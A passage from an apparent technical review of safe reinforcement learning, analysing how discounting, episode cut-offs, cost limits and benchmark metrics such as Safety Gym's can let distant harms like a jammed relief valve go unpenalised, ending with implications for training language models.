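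Chen and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor simulation results mainly to one-step updates, because the version with $\lambda = 0$ did almost as badly. They describe that version as the baseline with $\gamma = 1$, but with $\delta = 0.99$ it is algebraically the same as the discounted equation with $\gamma = 0.99$, so its results are not evidence that the discount was harmless. The version with $\lambda = 0.5$ is better evidence for their explanation. The weight it gives distant events is within about 1% of the weight with $\lambda = 0$, yet it doubled the warning time on flat ground by looking two steps ahead on average.

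The training schedule supports the same conclusion. The one-step targets came from a copy of the critic that moved 5% of the way towards the current critic every ten training steps. In 2,000 steps, information about a fall had time to travel back through only about ten states, apart from what the network inferred from similar states. The baseline would presumably have improved with longer training. Its final $\gamma$ was also only 0.99.

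On the physical robot the advantage is smaller and harder to interpret. When people pushed the robot, $\lambda = 0.5$ did best. Chen and colleagues suggest that long lookaheads depend on predictable motion, which noisy sensors on a real robot don't provide. The long lookahead did help with thrown balls, which follow a smooth path. But the $\lambda$ critics trained for the physical robot also had extra terms in their training objective that the discounted critic lacked. For the thrown balls, $\lambda = 0$ scored 28 percentage points higher than the discounted equation, although the two equations are the same. So nearly half of the 60-point gap between $\lambda = 0.99$ and the discounted baseline must come from something other than the lookahead.

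### Combining reward and safety in one value

A safety critic does not earn any reward by itself, so most systems train a second critic for the task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, merge the two. In their notation a positive margin $g$ is safe. Leaving out the adversarial disturbances that they also model, the joint value is

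$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma \min\Bigl\{r + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr],\; S(s,a)\Bigr\},$$

where $S$ is the discounted safety value of the policy that the agent is currently learning. The safety value acts as a cap. An action can't score highly, whatever reward it promises, if its safety value is low.

This method still discounts. Each of its two updates is a contraction when the other value stays fixed, and both proofs require $\gamma$ below 1. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the agent to a different action and make $S$ jump. Rao and colleagues therefore let the safety value learn faster than the joint value and prove, under several assumptions, that the process converges to the best safe policy.

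Distant harm can violate one of these assumptions, that the safety value is clearly negative for every action that might take the system out of the region where it can stay safe forever. Jamming the valve at step 100 is such an action, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ its safety value is the same as a healthy vessel's. Rao and colleagues describe the states with a non-negative safety value as the safe set only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

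Raising $\gamma$ has a price here too. The proof requires the designer to multiply the margin by a factor of at least

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,m},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $m$ is the smallest safety value that a safe policy can have before the scaling. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $m = 0.1$, the factor is 1,010 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10,010 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such large factors can make learning numerically unstable, and in practice they set the factor as high as training allows.

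They tested a neural version on 11 simulated tasks in which robots must stay upright or obey a speed limit while an adversary disturbs them. In 1,500 tests per task, the average cost never exceeded 0.03. A conventional method with a Lagrange multiplier averaged 153 on its worst task. A safety filter, which overrides a reward-seeking policy only near danger, kept the average cost at or below 0.35 but earned less reward on 10 of the 11 tasks. These results are strong, but here too, falls and speeding follow soon after the mistakes that cause them.

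### Working backwards from a fixed end

The looping state causes no problem if the run has a fixed end and the critic knows the time. The state's value at step $k$ then depends on its value at step $k+1$, a separate unknown, and the chain stops at the last step, where the value equals the margin. An episodic constraint therefore needs no discount. Geibel and Wysotzki could learn the risk of overflow in their 16-step tank problem without one.

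Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, apply the idea to much larger problems. They train the critic backwards from the final step, in blocks of time. Before freezing each block, they correct its estimates against simulated runs, because without a discount an error near the end can carry back to the beginning.

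In one test, two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck within eight seconds, which requires one driver to give way early. Feng and colleagues' policy succeeded from 99.7% of starting positions. Hsu and colleagues' discounted method predicted success from almost all of them but succeeded from only 3.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute such failures to policies and value estimates all changing at once during training, so the result does not directly measure the effect of discounting. They also tested their critic on a small physical car, where it overrode a badly tuned controller when necessary. The car completed ten laps without a collision. With the controller alone, it collided three times in the first lap.

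Like an episodic constraint, the critic does not count anything that happens after the final step. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any state, and it evaluates only actions at the extremes of their range, such as full braking or full acceleration.

### What a limited amount of data cannot settle

Even with better algorithms, no fixed amount of data can settle some questions about an endless run. In 2021, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin, and separately Rajeev Alur and colleagues, proved results of this kind. For the goal of never entering a bad state, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy and confidence required. Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to every goal expressible in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements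 such as "the vessel never bursts". The only exceptions are goals that a fixed number of steps always settles.

A finite record without failures cannot show whether a machine's hazard rate is zero, in which case it will never fail, or just very small. With a hazard rate of 1 in 100 million per step, a machine has a 99% chance of running for a million steps without failing, but it is certain to fail eventually. A longer record does not solve the problem, because a smaller hazard rate would make that record just as likely.

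Suppose the agent must choose between this machine and another that has a 50% chance of failing immediately but never fails if it survives. The first machine is the right choice if and only if its hazard rate is zero. A zero hazard rate and a small enough positive one fit the data almost equally well, so whichever machine the agent chooses, its probability of ever failing could be 50 percentage points higher than necessary.

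A discount removes the problem by making the score change gradually with the hazard rate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the machine's discounted cost is 0 if the hazard rate is zero and about 0.000001 if it is 1 in 100 million, so confusing the two rates hardly matters. A finite period also removes the problem. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of failure is 0 at the first rate and 0.00001 at the second.

A designer who wants to limit the probability of ever failing can instead assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose that any failure that can happen from the machine's working state has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance per step. If such a failure exists, the chance of 4,603 steps without it is below 1%, so a record that long is good evidence that no such failure exists. With finitely many states and a way to restart after each failure, the agent can test every action in every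 state this way and then estimate the probabilities of the transitions it has found. If the minimum is 1 in a billion, the same confidence takes about 4.6 billion steps without a failure for each action. In a finite system without randomness, one trial of each action in each state is enough.

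## What published algorithms constrain and what benchmarks measure

Benchmarks avoid endless runs by stopping each one after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000. They add up costs without a discount, although most of the algorithms they test are based on theory that uses a discounted constraint. Papers tend to write $d$ for the limit in both cases, so working out which constraint an algorithm has enforced takes some care.

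### A limit of 25 unsafe steps

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks for measuring whether agents respect safety constraints while they train. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. The safety score is the average total cost of an episode. Safety Gymnasium, the successor that most recent papers use, keeps this score, and the usual limit is 25. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, that limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, or 2.5%.

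Ray and colleagues motivate the benchmark with robots that should never injure the people around them, but a limit of 25 is better suited to harms that stop when the robot moves away. A one-off cost totals at most 1 per episode, so a controller that bursts its vessel in every episode would stay well within the limit. Even with a persistent cost, the late-catastrophe policy scores 0 over steps 0 to 999, because the episode ends one step before the explosion. Under Wagner and colleagues' threshold of zero, the controller that bursts its vessel in every episode would fail, but the late-catastrophe policy would still pass.

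The total also hides how the unsafe steps are distributed. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that it treats rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. They propose measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. A robot that clips a hazard 25 separate times scores 1, and a robot that sits in a hazard for 25 steps scores 25, although both have a total cost of 25. The measure would help with persistent harms but not with a one-off catastrophe, which is a run of length 1.

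Averaging over episodes also hides how cost is distributed among them. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) counts a round of training as safe if its average episode cost is at most 25. Each round has 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes. If 19 episodes have zero cost and the robot spends half of the last one in danger, the average is exactly 25 and the round counts as safe. The paper's final results are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but a rare and very dangerous run may not affect the published figure.

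### Which cost sets the multiplier

*CSPO* constrains discounted cost over an infinite horizon in its theory, but reports undiscounted episode costs in its results. Its training algorithm updates the Lagrange multiplier in proportion to $J_C - d$, with $d = 25$. The paper's training settings list a discount factor of 0.99 for all twelve methods. Eckel and colleagues also use $J_C$ for both the discounted cost in their constraint and the undiscounted episode total in the benchmark.

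The published results show fairly clearly which quantity the multiplier responded to. A cost of 0.025 at every step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted sum is only 2.5. If the algorithm had compared the discounted sum with 25, the multiplier would not have started to rise until the episode cost reached about 250. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO's average episode cost was between 23.4 and 24.4. For PPO-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the widely used algorithm PPO, it was between 22.0 and 26.8. The multiplier therefore almost certainly responded to the undiscounted total. (A discounted sum with a limit of 2.5 could produce similar figures, but the paper does not mention such a limit.)

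This is good news for safety, because a harm at step 900 raises the multiplier as much as one at step 10. But the multiplier only sets the price of harm. The agent also has to learn which of its actions caused the harm, and this part of the algorithm still discounts. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of documentation for a library of these algorithms, combines the two signals as

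$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda},$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost. An advantage is the difference between the expected future total after a particular action and the average for that state. The policy update makes actions with a positive $A$ more likely. The page lists a discount factor of 0.99.

Suppose the controller earns one extra unit of reward by jamming the relief valve at step 100, and the vessel bursts at step 1,000, in an episode just long enough to include the explosion. With a one-off cost and a limit of 0.01, the undiscounted episode cost is 1, so the multiplier rises in every round. But the cost advantage of the jam is only $0.99^{900}$, or 0.00012, so the formula favours the jam until $\lambda$ reaches about 8,500. Belouadah and colleagues' settings for PPO-Lag use a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 and 500 training rounds, which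 would bring $\lambda$ to about 17. The algorithm would therefore reinforce the jam throughout training, even though the episode cost includes the explosion in every round.

In practice the signal would be even weaker. These algorithms estimate advantages by blending observed costs with the critic's predictions, and a second parameter, usually 0.95, controls the blend. A cost observed $k$ steps later has a weight of $(0.99 \times 0.95)^k$, which is about $10^{-24}$ at 900 steps. Information about the explosion can therefore reach step 100 only through the critic, which passes it back over one short stretch at a time.

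CSPO might do better than PPO-Lag here, although Belouadah and colleagues designed it for a different purpose, to stop costs from swinging above and below the limit. While the constraint is violated, CSPO adds a correction to the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,w\,(J_C - d), \qquad w \approx \frac{1}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert^2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla J_C$ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. A distant harm produces a very small discounted gradient, so $w$ becomes large. With exact gradients, this would cancel much of the discount's effect. But the algorithm caps $w$, and any nearby hazards would enlarge the gradient and shrink the correction. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that gradient estimates may be noisy when costs are sparse, and a single explosion is a very sparse cost. Their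 tests involve speed limits and hazard zones, so they don't show whether the correction helps with distant harm.

### Adding an episode total to a discounted change

Many algorithms also predict how the next update will change the cost. *CSPO* and Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, both estimate the excess cost of a new policy as

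$$J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) - d + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_c].$$

Hazra and colleagues put this estimate into a penalty that also gives a small, limited bonus for staying below the limit. The formula is correct when $J_C$ is a discounted cost with the same $\gamma$. If the code uses the undiscounted episode total instead, it adds two quantities on different scales, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 and the episode has 1,000 steps.

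If a robot is in danger 3% of the time, its episode cost is 30, which is 5 above the limit. A new policy that is never in danger would have an average cost advantage of −0.03, so the formula predicts a cost of $30 - 3 = 27$, which is still above the limit. If the robot is in danger 2% of the time, its episode cost is 20, and the formula is too permissive. It would allow the share of time in danger to rise to 7%, for an episode cost of 70.

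Both errors are temporary, because each update changes the policy only a little and the next round measures the cost again. But they mean that a mathematical guarantee about the discounted problem does not apply to code that mixes the two quantities, even if the measured cost ends up close to 25.

### Converting the limit

Off-policy algorithms reuse data from earlier policies, which they keep in a replay buffer. They often judge safety by a critic's prediction of discounted cost, so an episode limit of 25 has to become a discounted one first. Several of them use the conversion

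$$d_\gamma = \frac{d\,(1-\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)\,H},$$

where $H$ is here the number of steps in the episode. The formula spreads the permitted cost evenly, $d/H$ per step, and takes the discounted sum. At $H = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 25$, the converted limit is 2.5.

Users can't always tell from an algorithm's settings whether it converts the limit. In the FSRL library, for example, the Lagrangian version of the off-policy algorithm SAC has a default discount factor of 0.99 and takes the cost limit as a separate setting. Someone who enters 25 needs to know whether the code will compare it with an episode total, convert it to a discounted limit, or compare it unconverted with a discounted prediction. Using the unconverted limit this way would make the constraint about ten times too lenient for evenly spread costs.

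Like the conversion from a rate in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, this one fails when costs are not evenly spread. A policy that is in danger for the last 500 steps has a discounted cost of

$$\frac{0.99^{500} - 0.99^{1000}}{0.01} = 0.65$$

from the start, well within the limit of 2.5, although its episode cost is 500. At the other end of the episode, three unsafe steps at the very beginning are enough to break the limit.

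Many implementations don't evaluate the critic only at the start, however. They average its predictions over states from the replay buffer. If those states come evenly from all steps of the current policy's episodes, a cost at step $k$ contributes to the prediction at every step up to $k$. Its total weight in the average is

$$\frac{1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^k}{H} = \frac{1-\gamma^{k+1}}{(1-\gamma)\,H}.$$

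After the first few hundred steps, this stays at about 0.1. The average is then close to a tenth of the episode cost, as it must be for a limit of 2.5 to replace one of 25.

| Unsafe steps | Episode cost (limit 25) | Discounted from the start (limit 2.5) | Average over visited states (limit 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance at every step | 25 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Last 500 steps | 500 | 0.65 | 49.9 |
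| First 3 steps | 3 | 2.97 | 0.006 |
| First 79 steps | 79 | 54.8 | 2.48 |

Averaging therefore corrects the error for late costs almost completely, at least when the critic is accurate. The policy with 500 unsafe steps exceeds both the original limit and the converted one by a factor of 20. The remaining error is that early costs now count for too little, so a robot can spend its first 79 steps in danger and still meet the converted limit.

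The correction is weaker when the buffer contains mostly old data. Suppose a new policy takes a different route and spends its last 500 steps in danger, while the critic predicts no cost from any of the older states. The average predicted cost exceeds 2.5 only after about 5% of the buffer comes from the new policy. In a buffer of a million steps, reaching that share takes about 50 episodes.

Averaging also does not correct the critic's predictions for individual actions, which the agent still uses to choose what to do. The algorithm detects from the average that the current policy is too dangerous, but the predicted cost of jamming the valve at step 100 is still tiny, whatever the average over other states.

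### An algorithm with an undiscounted constraint

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected undiscounted cost over an episode of $T$ steps, which is the same form the benchmarks use. The goal is for every policy to meet this limit, during training as well as at the end. The agent doesn't know exactly how its actions affect the world, so the algorithm samples many possible models of the world and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the real world.

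Since no sample is exactly right, the algorithm also tightens the limit. The safety margin is

$$\zeta\,\sqrt{n}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest error of the closest sample, $n$ is the number of state variables, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. The margin grows with the square of the episode's length. An episode ten times as long needs a margin 100 times as large, or a sample 100 times as close to the truth. An undiscounted guarantee over a long period is possible in this theory, but it quickly becomes expensive.

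In simulations of a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, the algorithm stayed within the limit in every training episode, while a version that used only the average model violated it. The experiments used 30 sampled models, the same number as the earlier algorithm ActSafe. Smaller margins than ActSafe requires were enough to keep the system safe.

For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the sampled models with five neural networks and estimate the cost by averaging a learned critic's predictions over starting states. They say their theorems don't cover this version. If the critic discounts future costs, late costs get less weight in this average than they would in an average over all visited states.

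They also tested this version on a remote-controlled car driving around a barrier of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 that allowed light contact. Averaged over three repetitions, the car stayed within the limit over 75 episodes of online training. The controller acted 60 times a second, so a discount factor of 0.99 would have given an effective horizon of only about 1.7 seconds. That may be long enough for avoiding a tyre but too short for preventing a battery from slowly overheating.

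### Experiments that vary the discount

The most direct test of how much the discount matters would be to train the same algorithm several times, changing only the discount factor for cost. Two experiments on small grids come close to this. Geibel and Wysotzki's method found the same policy with discounted and undiscounted risk, on a grid where danger was never far away. Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich found that an agent minimising discounted risk took longer to reach safety.

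Experiments with neural networks have not similarly isolated how discounting only the cost affects safety. Hsu and colleagues changed the agent's goal and the discount together, and Zhang and Ross compared discounted and average reward, not cost. Belouadah and colleagues varied the cost limit, the strength of their correction, and the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, but kept the discount factor at 0.99.

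Even a careful comparison of discount factors on the standard tasks might show little difference, because a robot that steers towards a hazard zone usually enters it within a few dozen steps, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ a cost 30 steps away keeps 74% of its weight. A useful test would vary the delay between a mistake and its consequence, for example from 10 to 1,000 steps, and train at several discount factors for each delay. It would also have to measure undiscounted cost for long enough that the harm has time to happen. The calculation for the jammed valve suggests that agents trained at 0.99 would do well at short delays and fail at long ones, but the critic's errors might matter more than the discount.

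### Language models

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often use no discount. A step is usually one token (a word or part of a word), and the main reward comes when the response is complete. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the score of a 1,000-token response would have a weight of 0.00004 at the first token, so the model would learn very little about how to begin an answer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions, without a discount. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 project that trains models to solve reasoning problems, also used no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

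A safety cost for the whole response would then count in full from the first token to the last. The cut-off moves to the end of the episode, as under any undiscounted episodic constraint, so its position depends on what the developer treats as an episode. If each reply in a conversation is a separate episode, training will not penalise the model's first reply for harm that appears in the tenth. If the episode is a programming task that ends when the tests pass, the constraint will not count the harm when a backup script written during the task deletes the wrong files a month later.

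The developer can account for some of this later harm by adding a cost at the end of the episode for its estimated likelihood. A reviewer or a second model could read the script, estimate a 20% chance that it will destroy data and assign a cost of 0.2 at the last token. With $\gamma = 1$, the whole 0.2 counts towards every earlier decision. The constraint then depends on an accurate forecast, and a reviewer who checks only whether the tests pass will still give the script a cost of zero.
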